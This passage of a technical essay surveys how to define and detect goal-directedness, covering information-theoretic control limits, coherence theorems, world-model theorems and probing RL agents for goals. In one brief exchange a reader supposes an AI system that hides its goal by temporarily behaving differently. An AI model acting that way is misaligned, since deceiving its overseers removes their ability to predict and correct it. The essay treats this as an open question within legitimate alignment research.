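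This works for the bacterium, but it seems to make the rock count as an optimiser again, since a rock's present state strongly influences its state in a thousand years. In the same reply, Wentworth says that the post omits another necessary condition, that the optimisation must survive changes in the environment, and that a rock looks unlike an optimiser because it lacks this property. So distance has to be combined with something like Flint's robustness. If you chip a rock, it stays chipped, whereas a bacterium that you move away from its food can swim back.

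Another commenter asked about an agent that cares only about things very close to itself. Wentworth answered, "I probably just don't care about that agent", because it would stay in its own corner of the universe. This is a good reason to start by studying systems that influence distant things, but it doesn't show that a system without such influence has no goals.

### How much information steering requires

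A system that steers the world to a particular state usually has to respond to the state the world is already in. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on how much a system can achieve without doing so. Let X be the state of the world before the action, A the action and S the state afterwards. The theorem measures steering by how far it reduces entropy, the average uncertainty about the state:

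H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x).

A controller is blind if its action doesn't depend on the state of the world, so that I(X;A) = 0. A hand brake works in this way. Other controllers are sighted, and I(X;A) measures how much information about the world they use. (Control engineers call the two kinds open-loop and closed-loop.) The theorem is

H(X) − H(S) ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X;A),

where ΔH_blind is the largest reduction in entropy that any blind controller could achieve with the same set of actions, starting from any probabilities for X. Each bit by which a controller beats this baseline therefore requires at least one bit of information about the world.

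In Touchette and Lloyd's main example, the world is a single bit that the controller can flip or leave alone. The bit is like a lamp that is equally likely to be on or off, with a button that switches it. If you press the button without looking, the lamp is still equally likely to be on or off. No blind policy can reduce the uncertainty, so ΔH_blind is zero. If you look first and press only when the lamp is on, it always ends up off.

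| Controller | Information used, I(X;A) | Entropy afterwards | Entropy removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses without looking | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Looks, but misreads the lamp one time in ten | 0.531 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| Looks and never misreads the lamp | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All values are in bits. In each row, the entropy removed equals the information used, so these controllers reach the theorem's limit.

Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, give a proof that shows where the limit comes from. Consider only the occasions on which a sighted controller takes a particular action a. On these occasions it does exactly what a blind controller that always chose a would do, in a world where the probabilities of the starting states were P(x|a). It therefore can't reduce the entropy by more than ΔH_blind. Averaging over all the actions gives

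H(S|A) ≥ H(X|A) − ΔH_blind.

H(S) is at least as large as H(S|A), because on average you can't become less certain of the state by learning the action. Therefore

H(X) − H(S) ≤ H(X) − H(X|A) + ΔH_blind,

and H(X) − H(X|A) is the mutual information I(X;A).

The proof also shows why the baseline has to allow for any starting probabilities. Suppose a ball is equally likely to come down a left or a right chute, and you put a cup under one of them. If you choose correctly, the ball lands in the cup, and if not, it bounces into one of the four corners of the room with equal probability. Choosing blindly raises the entropy from 1 bit to 2, while seeing which chute the ball is in lets you reduce it to 0. One bit of information has improved the result by 2 bits, which would break the rule if the baseline covered only these starting probabilities. But it also covers a ball that is certain to come down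 the left chute, and putting the cup there without looking would keep the entropy at 0. ΔH_blind is therefore 0, not −1, and the sighted controller's reduction of 1 bit is the most the theorem permits.

When every action changes the entropy by the same amount, a controller gets the full benefit of its information exactly when you can't infer anything about the action from the final state. If the lamp is always off afterwards, you can't tell whether anyone pressed the button. Similarly, if you know that a good thermostat is set to 21 degrees, you can't tell how long the heater ran by finding the room at 21.

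The theorem doesn't identify a goal. A person who always turns the lamp on removes as much entropy as one who always turns it off, because entropy depends only on the probabilities of the states, not on which states they are. Some goals, such as shuffling a pack of cards, also require entropy to rise. Touchette and Lloyd say that controlling a system takes more than limiting its entropy.

A controller can also use information without the theorem implying that it did. Suppose the person in the room could smash the lamp, which would leave it dark whether it had been on or off. A blind controller could then remove 1 bit, so ΔH_blind would be 1. Someone who looked at the lamp and switched it off would do no better than this baseline, so the theorem would not imply that they had looked.

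If we replaced entropy with expected utility to bring in the goal, the corresponding inequality would hold whether or not the controller looked at the lamp. If the lamp is worth 1 when it is off and 0 when it is on, a blind controller can gain at most 1 from any starting probabilities, by pressing the button when the lamp is certain to be on. No controller can gain more than that. Other measures of success may do better. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) reports that Delvenne and Sandberg extended the analysis from entropy to more general convex cost functions.

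*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* represents the goal as a code, fixed in advance, for describing the world. Optimising then means making the world's state shorter to describe in that code, which is equivalent to maximising expected utility. Suppose the code uses 1 bit for "off" and 3 bits for "on". A lamp that starts out equally likely to be on or off takes 2 bits to describe on average. It takes 1 bit if someone always turns it off and 3 bits if someone always turns it on. The results for these two people differ only because whoever chose the code gave "off" the shorter description.

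The information in Touchette and Lloyd's theorem is also only about the current state of the world. Knowing that the lamp is on is different from knowing that the button changes it. Theorems about whether capable agents must contain a model of the world are about the second kind of knowledge. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculate how much of it you can get from an optimal policy.

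### Freezing the agent

Bostock's *Differential Optimization Reframes and Generalizes Utility-Maximization* measures steering by comparing a world in which the agent can respond to events with one in which its outputs are frozen. Suppose each degree of extra cold outside lowers the room temperature by half a degree when the heater's output is frozen, but by a twentieth of a degree when the thermostat is working. The thermostat has reduced the weather's influence by a factor of ten. If an agent removes an earlier variable's influence completely, the post calls that variable a "victim". Turning the thermostat's dial, by contrast, affects the room only when the heater is free to respond. The post calls such variables "utility-like", so this method can find something like an internal goal without assuming one exists. A commenter objected that knowing what a system responds to doesn't tell you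 what it wants. Both football teams respond to the ball, but they want different things done with it. The reply was that the ball is a victim, because the players force it towards a goal wherever it starts, and that the position of the opponents' goal is utility-like. This deals with the ball but not with the general objection, since the dial on a thermostat wired backwards would be utility-like too. The post also leaves open how to decide which variables make up the agent.

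### What an internal goal adds

Accounts that need no internal goal apply to more systems. The robot that ran on a list of 105 million moves was a problem for the screening-off criterion because it had no register to vary. Under Flint's definition it is an optimising system, like the planner, because it reaches the library from any junction despite the closed streets. The thermostat wired backwards is no problem either, because nobody has to decide what the numbers on its dial mean. You can also study how a tree grows without first finding a part of it that represents a full-grown tree.

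But you can't use these accounts to work out what would happen if the same system had another goal. Suppose a thermostat has been set to 21 degrees all winter, and the room has returned to 21 every time someone opened a window. A heater permanently fixed at 21 would have produced the same record, so you can't learn from the record whether either device could keep the room at 18. You would have to check whether the device has a dial and what happens when you turn it.

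Without a goal variable, you also can't tell whether a goal affects anything besides the outcome. If you leave the switches of both delivery robots in one position, each robot reliably reaches the library, and they seem to steer equally well. You would discover that one robot also uses the settings to choose between scenic paths and fast roads only by changing them. With a single fixed goal, I(A;G|S) is zero for every system, so the first part of the screening-off criterion can't reveal this difference either.

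Flint partly makes up for this with another property, retargetability. A system is retargetable if a microscopic change would give it a different target and leave it just as robust. Changing a few memory registers can make a robot take a vase to a different place, but no such change will make a ball roll to a different part of the valley. The tree is in between, because to give it leaves of another shape you would have to alter the DNA in all its cells. A retargetable system has a part that can differ while the rest stays the same, and this part can serve as G. But Flint doesn't require an optimising system to be retargetable.

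## Which variables count as the future

A dial or a register can serve as G, but someone has to choose the future state S that the screening-off criterion uses. Other definitions require a similar choice. Flint has to pick a target set, and anyone who attributes a utility function to a system has to say what the utilities depend on. With enough freedom in this choice, you can attribute a goal to almost any system.

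### Records of the action

Let H(A|S) be the uncertainty about the action that remains once you know S. Learning the goal can't remove more uncertainty than there is, so

0 ≤ I(A;G|S) ≤ H(A|S).

If S includes a full record of the action, H(A|S) is zero, so every system meets the first part of the criterion. The second part also holds whenever the goal affects the action, because S contains at least as much information about the goal as the action does.

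Suppose the twitching creature has a switch that selects its left or right leg. Someone sets the switch by a coin toss, and a camera films the result. If S is the film, I(A;G|S) is 0 and I(G;S) is 1 bit, so the creature passes the test. We would then have to say that it pursues a film of itself twitching a particular leg.

Adding a partial record of the route to S reduces I(A;G|S), but not to zero. For example, if the robot with two switches leaves tracks that indicate the wrong kind of route one time in ten, adding the tracks to S reduces I(A;G|S) from 1 bit to 0.47 bits.

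As far as physicists can tell, the basic laws of nature don't destroy information, so in principle a complete microscopic description of the world next year would determine which route the robot took today. If S were that description, every system whose switch had any effect would pass. Nobody could obtain such a description, so S always leaves out most of the detail, and the result depends on which detail it leaves out.

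S can also leave out too much. Suppose a thermostat is equally likely to be set to 18, 19, 21 or 22 degrees, the weather is always the same, and the room always reaches the set temperature. The heating time reveals the setting, so I(A;G) is 2 bits. If S is the temperature to the nearest degree, I(G;S) is also 2 bits and the thermostat passes. If S records only whether the room is above 20 degrees, I(G;S) falls to 1 bit and the same working thermostat fails by 1 bit. If S records only whether the house is still standing, I(G;S) is 0 and the thermostat fails both parts.

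In a plain chain, adding detail to S never turns a pass into a failure, because I(G;S) can only rise. It can do so when something besides the goal affects the action. Suppose the robot's second switch selects either the rule "path in dry weather, road in wet" or its reverse. If half of all days are wet, the kind of route alone reveals nothing about this switch, and the robot passes with the destination as S. If S also includes whether the streets are wet, the route reveals the switch's setting, and the robot fails by 1 bit. An observer who left out the weather would miss the goal's effect on the choice of route.

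### Utilities over histories and final states

Utility functions have a similar weakness. Rohin Shah's argument that every behaviour maximises some utility function uses a simple construction. Take any policy that chooses an action a after a history h, the full sequence of what the agent has seen and done so far. Then define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would choose a after h, and 0 otherwise,

and add up the results over time. The policy gets 1 at every step, and any other choice gets 0.

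Suppose the twitching creature will break down after 100 twitches unless it stops once for repairs. Stopping loses it 1 point but might gain it thousands, so twitching until it breaks isn't the best policy. The construction has to rule this out, which it can do by giving no further points after the first departure from the policy.

The construction works because a history includes the actions, just as the film does. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes illustrates the difference this makes with a restaurant customer who pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then another cent to swap back, and so on. The customer is wasting money if they care only about which pizza they end up with, but not if they enjoy making the waiter run back and forth. If preferences can concern what happens along the way, no behaviour is clear evidence of a mistake.

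Wentworth and David Lorell show in *A simple toy coherence theorem* that the freedom disappears if only the final state has value. They consider an agent that moves between states in a deterministic world and always sees which state it is in. Suppose it could go anywhere at each step but always stays where it is. If it stays at the library when it could go to the station, the library must be at least as good a place to end up. If it also stays at the station when it starts there, the reverse must hold, so the two are equally good. The same reasoning applies to every pair of states, so this behaviour is best only for an agent that doesn't care where it ends up.

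By the general theorem, the policies that fit no goal except complete indifference are exactly those whose inconsistent choices link all the final states as equal in value. Suppose that at the last step a robot chooses the library over the station from a northern junction, but the station over the library from a southern one. Any goal that explains both choices must value the two places equally. If the robot is inconsistent in the same way about the station and a museum, all three places must have equal value, and the only goal about where it ends up that fits its behaviour is indifference between them. If instead it goes to the museum whenever it can, a goal that values the museum more highly can explain its behaviour.

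If you can also assign rewards to earlier steps, every policy is again the best for some set of rewards, because you can reward each of its moves enough to outweigh everything that comes later. Wentworth and Lorell compare this with electric fields, where a suitable arrangement of charges can produce any field, but only some fields are possible in regions without charges.

The theorem also depends on different routes leading to the same state. If the state records which junction the robot came through, "at the library from the north" and "at the library from the south" are different outcomes, and the robot's choices are no longer inconsistent. If no two routes meet, every route is the best way to reach its end state because it is the only way. The first part of the screening-off criterion also becomes vacuous in that case, since no two routes lead to the same S.

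Restricting utility to final states excludes some behaviour, but not the stone's, which still fits "lower is better". The proof also assumes that the agent can see the whole state of the world. Wentworth and Lorell say it breaks down completely if the agent is uncertain about the present state.

### Goals about things the agent can't see

Uncertainty brings a different difficulty. Suppose Mr Jones controls the sprinkler at a holiday cottage he never visits, and wants its lawn to be healthy. The lawn dries out if it gets neither rain nor sprinkling, and becomes waterlogged if it gets both. Each morning he learns whether the sky is clear (a 10% chance of rain) or cloudy (an 80% chance). The third column of the table gives the chance of a healthy lawn, and the last column gives that chance after someone installs drains that prevent waterlogging.

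| Sky | Sprinkler | Without drains | With drains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | On | 90% | 100% |
| Clear | Off | 10% | 10% |
| Cloudy | On | 20% | 100% |
| Cloudy | Off | 80% | 80% |

If there are no drains, Mr Jones turns the sprinkler on when the sky is clear and off when it is cloudy. His neighbour Mr Smith doesn't care about lawns, but values the four combinations of sky and sprinkler at 0.9, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8. Given the same controls, he does exactly what Mr Jones does.

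You can always construct a Mr Smith, with the same rewriting that turned a goal about a distant outcome into a goal about the action. Wentworth's version for hidden variables X adds what the agent observes, O:

u′(O, A) = E[u(X) | O, do(A)].

An agent that maximises u′ behaves exactly like one that maximises u, even though u′ depends only on what the agent sees and does. So watching an agent in one environment can't show whether it cares about anything beyond its own observations and actions.

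An obvious way to tell Mr Jones and Mr Smith apart is to change how the environment works. Once Mr Jones hears about the drains, he leaves his sprinkler on whatever the weather. Mr Smith's tastes haven't changed, so he still turns his off on cloudy days. Kenton and colleagues' causal test uses this kind of change to find out what an agent's policy responds to.

The reply distinguishes the two men but doesn't refute the identity. Mr Jones changes his behaviour only because he has heard about the drains, and this news is another observation. If you include it in O, the formula gives a table of eight values, and someone with exactly those tastes would act like Mr Jones both before and after the change. If Mr Jones never hears about the drains, he carries on as before and still matches Mr Smith. Some longer table will fit the behaviour however many environments you try.

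The reply does show that the two explanations differ in how much they predict. If you know that Mr Jones wants a healthy lawn and have a description of the drains, you can predict what he will do, whereas a list of his tastes has to be extended for each new circumstance. Kosoy's penalty for complicated utility functions would therefore favour the lawn explanation, which is a reason to prefer it but doesn't prove the other false.

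Adam Shimi's *Locality of goals* ranks goals by how far from the system you have to look to check whether it has achieved them. The shorter the distance, the more local the goal. Making a sensor read 23 is about as local as possible, keeping a room at 23 degrees is less local, and preventing all deaths from cancer is not local at all. Shimi takes the contrast between the sensor and the room from Dennett, who noted that you could connect a thermostat's mechanism to other devices and have it regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Its workings therefore don't tie its goal to heat or to a room. Dennett thought that as a system gets richer senses and more varied behaviour, it fits fewer environments. Eventually only one interpretation is practical, although others remain possible in principle.

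The screening-off criterion doesn't determine whether a goal is local or distant. Suppose that on half of all evenings the sun shines on a thermostat's sensor and makes it read 3 degrees too high. The dial setting G is 18 or 21 with equal probability, and the sensor always reaches the set reading. If S is the sensor reading, I(G;S) is 1 bit. If S is the actual room temperature, I(G;S) is only 0.5 bits, because a room temperature of 18 degrees could result from either setting. But I(A;G|S) is zero in both cases, so the thermostat meets the criterion under both descriptions. You could prefer the description with the higher I(G;S), which is the sensor reading, but as a general rule this would also favour records of the action.

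A commenter on Shimi's essay questions whether the distinction can be drawn, arguing that any system has to check its goals through its own inputs, memory and outputs, so a goal about the environment is a goal about all three together. Wentworth's identity gives this objection some support. However, the objection concerns how a system could know it had succeeded, which is a separate question from what its goal is, since Mr Jones can want a healthy lawn without ever finding out whether he has one.

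### How far behaviour limits prediction

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much an observer can predict about an agent in a new environment. They assume the agent maximises a known utility and has correct beliefs about the results of each of its decisions in the old environment. The observer sees the decisions and their results, but not the agent's model of how the world produces those results.

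Their main example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments. We can describe it using five equally common kinds of patient, two of which have good blood pressure. Treatment 1 works for both of those kinds, and treatment 0 works for only one of them. Each treatment also works for one of the other three kinds. Treatment 1 therefore works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%, so the system chooses treatment 1.

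Now suppose doctors use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which gives all of them good blood pressure. Nobody has seen how the treatments affect the last three kinds of patient in this condition. Bellot and colleagues give two models that fit the original data perfectly. In one, treatment 1 works for 80% of these patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other, treatment 1 works for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. The system might have learned either model, so the observer can't tell which treatment it will choose.

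The data still provide some information. Among patients who already had good blood pressure, treatment 1 was better by one fifth of all patients. The remaining three fifths could all favour either treatment, so treatment 1's advantage must lie between

1/5 − 3/5 = −0.4 and 1/5 + 3/5 = 0.8.

Without any data, it could have been anywhere from −1 to 1. In a case as simple as this, you can rule out a decision exactly when another decision's lead in the cases you have seen is larger than the share of cases you haven't seen. If four of the five kinds had started with good blood pressure and treatment 1 had led by two fifths among them, you could have ruled out treatment 0. The paper's first theorem gives the general condition and shows that whenever it isn't met, two models exist that fit the data but disagree about the decision.

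Seeing the agent in more environments narrows the range. But if the agent knows that some part of the environment will change but not how, the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the agent did before. This limits what an observer can conclude from testing a system in varied circumstances, because the next change may affect something that has never varied.

These results assume that the observer knows what the agent wants. Bellot and colleagues also consider a system that has come to pursue its own notion of health instead of the measured one. An observer who knows nothing about how the two are related cannot make any prediction. If the system counts as healthy at least 90% of the cases that the measurement does, treatment 1's advantage must lie between −0.64 and 0.82, a wider range than before. Mr Smith's tastes and Mr Jones's wish for a healthy lawn are also two notions of success.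 To predict what either man will do once there are drains, an observer has to assume something about which variables his utility depends on.

### Promises

The choice of S matters most for agents that care how they act. Suppose a woman is selling a car with a hidden fault, and a coin toss decides whether her employer makes her promise to tell buyers about it. She keeps her promises, but says nothing if she hasn't made one. Everyone who doesn't hear about the fault buys the car, and so do half of those who hear about it. G is whether she has promised, A is whether she tells the buyer, and S is whether she sells the car.

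If the car is unsold, she must have told the buyer. If it is sold, there is a one in three chance that she did, and knowing whether she made the promise would show whether she told the buyer. I(A;G|S) is therefore about 0.69 bits, and she fails the test. I(G;S) is about 0.31 bits, but only because keeping the promise loses her sales, which she doesn't want. If every buyer bought the car even when told, I(G;S) would be zero and I(A;G|S) would be 1 bit, as for a robot whose only switch selects the kind of route.

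A person who will not lie, whatever her goal, can still meet the definition. If G is whether she wants to sell a car or a van, and she describes both honestly, her honesty doesn't depend on G and so doesn't violate the definition. She fails to meet it only if the possible values of G include being willing to lie.

You could accept the result and say that the seller pursues a sale within limits set by her promise, and that keeping the promise isn't a goal. Goal-directedness then keeps a clear meaning, which is acting for the sake of what comes afterwards. This also fits Byrnes's view that agents, like people, can have both preferences about future states and other preferences. Byrnes sketches an AI system that would judge each plan both by how many paperclips it leads to and by how well it fits the idea that humans remain in control. The second standard differs from a ranking of final states,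 because "humans end up in control" would permit a plan that took control away from people and gave it back much later. A commenter objected that the proposal was too abstract and should be written down mathematically.

The drawback of this option is that keeping a promise can look as purposeful as anything else people do. A seller who is keeping a promise to speak up will write a letter if the phone is dead. Someone who knew only that she wanted a sale would also wrongly predict that she would keep quiet.

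The alternative is to widen S to include whether she told the buyer. Philosophers have made a similar move to defend the rule that preferences shouldn't run in circles. Someone might prefer staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. The circle disappears if staying at home after turning down Rome is a different option from staying at home after turning down mountaineering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) reports John Broome's view that the description of an option should reflect the context of the choice if that context affects how the agent sees the option.

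With this wider S, the seller meets the criterion, but so does the creature in front of the camera. Following Broome, you could add to S only what matters to the agent, which would presumably exclude the twitches. But the criterion was supposed to help find out what matters to an agent. Asking the agent instead would work for a person but not for a bacterium.

A wider S may also misdescribe what the agent cares about. If the seller wanted only a signed form saying that the buyer knew about the fault, she could forge it. If she wanted as many promises as possible to be kept, she would break her own whenever this led two colleagues to keep theirs. Many people who keep promises would do neither. Defining S as "she herself tells this buyer" would exclude these cases, but S would then just redescribe the action.

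A compromise is to add only results that the agent could bring about in several ways. "The buyer knows about the fault" qualifies, because the seller can phone or write. The criterion then tests whether the promise affects the seller's choice between phoning and writing. The creature can still pass if its twitches are sometimes fast and sometimes slow, whichever leg it uses, and S records only which leg moved. Telling the two cases apart requires blocking the usual means. If the phone is dead half the time and the seller writes instead, the buyer still hears about the fault whenever the seller has promised, and I(A;G|S) stays at zero. If someone holds the creature's legs still half the time, it keeps sending signals to the selected leg, S records no movement, and I(A;G|S) rises to 0.5 bits.

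## Is there an internal goal to condition on?

The screening-off criterion needs an internal goal G, such as the setting of a thermostat's dial, as well as a future state S. A bacterium has no dial, and neither does a neural network unless its designers gave it one, so you would have to find something inside the system that plays the same role. If goal-directedness is purely a matter of how a system behaves, a goal-directed system may not contain any such thing.

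### Behaviour or structure

Adam Shimi defended the behavioural view in 2020, arguing that goal-directedness should depend only on behaviour. People who work on AI safety ask whether a system is goal-directed because they want to predict its other properties, such as whether it is safe and how well it competes with other systems. Shimi argued that these properties depend only on what the system does, so if two systems always did the same thing but differed in goal-directedness, the difference would be useless for predicting those properties. "Behaviour" here means what the system would do in every possible environment, which nobody could observe. Shimi therefore accepted that in practice you have to look inside a system to work out how goal-directed it is, but treated what you find there as evidence and not as part of the definition.

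Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied with a comparison to anger. Anger helps you predict whether someone will hit you, although an angry person may just go to bed. It is also hard to define by behaviour, because people can fake it. Shimi conceded that the argument from prediction probably failed, but kept the conclusion. If someone would act exactly the same way in every situation whether they were angry or pretending, the difference wouldn't matter to anyone who only wanted to avoid being hit.

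A planner and a lookup table that copies it are such a pair. Ngo answered that two generally intelligent systems with identical behaviour but different thinking are so unlike anything we will encounter that they shouldn't shape our concepts. Similarly, a rocket engine and a door handle would have the same length at the speed of light, but engineers don't need a concept of length that allows for this. Ngo also pointed out that you could hardly tell from AlphaGo's games whether it was searching ahead or using one of its networks alone, yet knowing which it was doing helps you predict its moves in positions you haven't seen.

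Another commenter found a gap in Shimi's argument. Suppose that goal-directedness is something inside a system that causes its behaviour, and that the behaviour causes any harm. Behaviour then screens off goal-directedness from harm, so you can agree that safety depends only on behaviour and still hold that goal-directedness is internal. This seems to defeat the argument, though its conclusion may still be true.

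In *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* (2021), Shimi calls the earlier posts "confused and confusing", thanks Ngo for the comments, and argues more modestly that we don't yet know which behaviours a goal-directed system would show. Shimi says finding out would be progress even for someone who wants a structural definition, since any such structure has to make the system behave in some ways and not others. When a reader asked about a system that hides its goal by temporarily behaving differently, Shimi replied that it would eventually have to act on the goal to achieve it. By contrast, Mark Xu's *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* (2021) sets out a "mechanistic" notion that depends on how an agent represents and uses its goal.

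The screening-off criterion is hard to classify as a test of either behaviour or internal structure. If you count the dial as one of the system's inputs, the criterion is purely behavioural, because it depends only on how the system acts at each setting. But someone has to find the dial before applying the criterion, and that usually means looking inside the system.

### Does acting like an agent require being built like one?

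The disagreement would matter much less if everything that behaved like an agent had to contain a goal. In 2019 Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, meaning roughly a model of the world, a goal, and a search for outputs that the model predicts will lead to the goal.

Garrabrant didn't accept a giant lookup table as a direct counterexample, because the only way to produce one might be to have something agent-like search for it, as the engineer's planner did. The full version of the conjecture therefore allows the architecture to be in the program, in its causal history, or in whatever process brought it to your attention. When a commenter asked about the Sphex wasp, which does the same thing whenever it meets the same stimulus, Garrabrant was willing to count evolution as the agent-like process behind it. This is close to what Kenton and colleagues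 say about thermostats and their designers. An agent-like process in the system's past doesn't help in applying the criterion, though, because G has to be something you can change in the system as it is now.

*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) tries to make the question precise. Its working hypothesis is that an agent has three parts: a world model that it updates from observations, a planning module, and a representation of its values. The proposal is to take a large class of possible policies, run each in many environments, keep those that do well, and ask how much of this structure they must have. The environments need to be varied because a robot that always keeps its hand on the left wall, for example, will get out of every maze without loops, even though nobody would call it much of an agent.

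The post suggests excluding lookup tables by limiting the length of a policy's description, since a table needs a row for every sequence of observations. The hoped-for theorem would give the minimum amount of agent structure a policy could have, based on its description length, running time and performance. The post says this is not yet even a conjecture, because nobody has defined "agent structure", and that a disproof would be just as exciting. *Agent structure problem*, a short page on the same question, calls it a "pre-formal conjecture".

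Even a proof might not establish the internal goal G that the criterion requires. Only the representation of values could serve as G, and a system could have a world model and a planner with its values built into both, so that the values could not be changed separately.

### What success reveals about the world

Researchers have proved more about world models than about goals. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that adapts well to a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. In the proof, they mix two changes in different proportions and see where the agent's decision switches.

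For example, suppose an experimenter makes it rain on Mr Jones's lawn with probability q and tells him what q is. The sprinkler alone always keeps the lawn healthy, rain alone does so 80% of the time, and both together ruin it. The chance of a healthy lawn is 1 − q with the sprinkler on and 0.8q with it off, and these are equal when q is 5/9. An observer who knew everything except the 80% figure could work it out by finding the value of q at which Mr Jones stops using the sprinkler. The proof does this for the direct causes of what the agent wants, then for their causes, and so on.

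The theorem assumes that the agent learns of each change directly and doesn't have to detect it. It also assumes that the agent's decision affects its utility only directly, which excludes most cases where someone changes the world in several steps.

Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), in *General agents need world models*, study agents that can pursue many goals in one environment. The agent's policy takes a goal as an input, along with the history so far. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. The number of sub-goals in the longest sequence is called its depth. The theorem covers any deterministic agent that achieves every goal up to depth n with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. By looking only at which action the agent chooses for each goal, you can estimate the probability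 P of any one-step change in the environment with an error of at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

For an agent with δ = 0.1 and n = 101, you could estimate a probability of 30% to within about 7 percentage points. With n = 10,001, the error would be at most 0.7 points.

You get the estimate by offering the agent a choice. Suppose a robot has to push ten times against a stiff door that opens 30% of the time. Its goal is either to press the red button first and then have the door open at most k times, or to press the blue button first and then have the door open more than k times. The door opens at most twice with probability 0.38 and at most three times with probability 0.65, so the best robot presses blue when k is 2 and red when k is 3. If you see it switch between these two values, you can infer that the door opens between about 26% and 36% of the time, and more pushes would narrow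 that range.

A second theorem shows that none of this works for an agent that only has to reach a goal state in a single step. There is an optimal agent of that kind whose choices are compatible with any transition probabilities.

Richens and colleagues also tried the method on an agent trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent violated the theorem's main assumption because it failed completely on some goals at every depth. The recovered model was still fairly accurate on average, and its error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agent became able to handle deeper goals.

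*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes act at random and to environments they can't fully observe. An agent that randomises must achieve more than half of the best possible success rate. Otherwise it could toss a coin between the red and blue buttons for every k, and its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough, which makes the assumption about the agent much weaker.

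Cifuentes points out that, oddly, the extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. For the goals in the proof, the best policy is to make the right first choice and then wander at random, because there is no penalty for taking a long time. The goals concern the real states, so the agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. If they concerned only what the agent observes, it would not need to know the hidden world. The theorem assumes that the agent chooses well and doesn't show how it could have learned to.

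Harwood and colleagues require success at only one goal. They consider an environment with n states and m actions, about which you initially know nothing, and a reward that is higher in some states than in others. Learning which deterministic policy is optimal gives you exactly

n log₂ m bits

about the environment. For a town with 100 junctions and four exits from each, this is 200 bits. The result holds whether the agent adds up its rewards over a fixed time, discounts later ones or cares about the long-run average.

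The proof uses a symmetry among the mⁿ deterministic policies. If one policy is optimal in an environment, swapping the effects of the actions on which it differs from another policy gives an environment in which the other is optimal. Each policy is therefore optimal in an equal share of the possible environments, so learning which one is optimal reduces the number of possible environments by a factor of mⁿ.

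Suppose a lamp has two buttons, and you don't know what they do. Someone presses the left button whenever the lamp is off and the right one whenever it is on. If you know that they want the lamp on and are choosing as well as possible, you learn that the left button is better for turning it on and the right one is better for keeping it on. If you know that they want it off, you learn the opposite. If you don't know what they want, their choices give you no evidence about it, because by the same symmetry each of the four possible policies is equally likely under either goal. So the policy's 2 bits are information about the environment only if you already know the goal.

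A plain list can also hold all of this information. A list of n entries, each of which is one of m actions, takes n log₂ m bits, exactly the amount in the theorem. Harwood and colleagues therefore make no claim about what form a world model must take inside an agent.

Richens and colleagues likewise say they have shown that a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. They compare their method, which derives a world model from a policy and a goal, with two older problems. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model. Richens and colleagues supply the goal and define their agent as having a separate variable for it, so the theorem can't show that a capable agent must have such a variable.

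### Looking for a goal in trained systems

You can also look for an internal goal inside a trained system. Much of this work builds on John Wentworth's suggestion of "retargeting the search". If a system contains a general search process, he suggests finding the part that specifies what it is searching for and overwriting it. *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent update post* notes that this also requires knowing how the system encodes the new goal.

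*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) describes an attempt to do this with a network of about 5 million parameters, trained by reinforcement learning on a billion steps of Craftax. Craftax is a simple two-dimensional game, similar to Minecraft, in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. The game rewards many achievements, most of which have prerequisites, so it seemed a good place to look for an agent that kept track of its current goal.

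The author trained linear probes (simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity) to predict the agent's next achievement, the next item it would gather, the next item it would craft, and the next square it would interact with. The probes were accurate, but so were probes given only the raw observation of the game, because a player's surroundings and inventory usually make the next sensible step obvious. Pushing the network's activity in the directions the probes had found didn't make the agent pursue anything else.

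Changing the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, worked better. The author trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps on each of twelve narrower rewards, such as killing cows, making torches or putting stone on water, and penalised large changes to the weights. The author then copied only the most-changed weights into the original agent. Between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights were enough for it to match the fully retrained copy on the new task, on average over 1,000 games.

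Several results suggest that these weights are related to particular goals. Training for the same reward in five separate runs changed many of the same weights. The weights for hunting zombies overlapped a good deal with those for hunting skeletons. When the author copied in the weights for two tasks at once, the agent mostly pursued both.

The author still doubts that the agent plans. Training it to gather coal may only have strengthened reflexes it already had, such as mining coal when some is in sight. The agent also seemed to need a separate set of weights for each task, rather than having one place where you could put any goal. You could still let G be the choice of which weights to copy in, since the rest of the network stays the same. But those 50,000 numbers can hold skills and habits as well as a target. The lookup table had a similar problem, since the whole table could serve as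 G only by including everything the robot did.

According to the post, Mini and colleagues (2023) had more success. They found a feature inside a maze-solving agent that was imperfectly correlated with the real goal, and they could alter the agent's behaviour by changing that feature.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The model saw a text map of a grid and chose one step at a time towards a goal square. The grids had sides of 7 to 15 squares and ranged from open floors to mazes. The researchers made 10 grids for each combination of size and wall density and ran the model 10 times on each grid.

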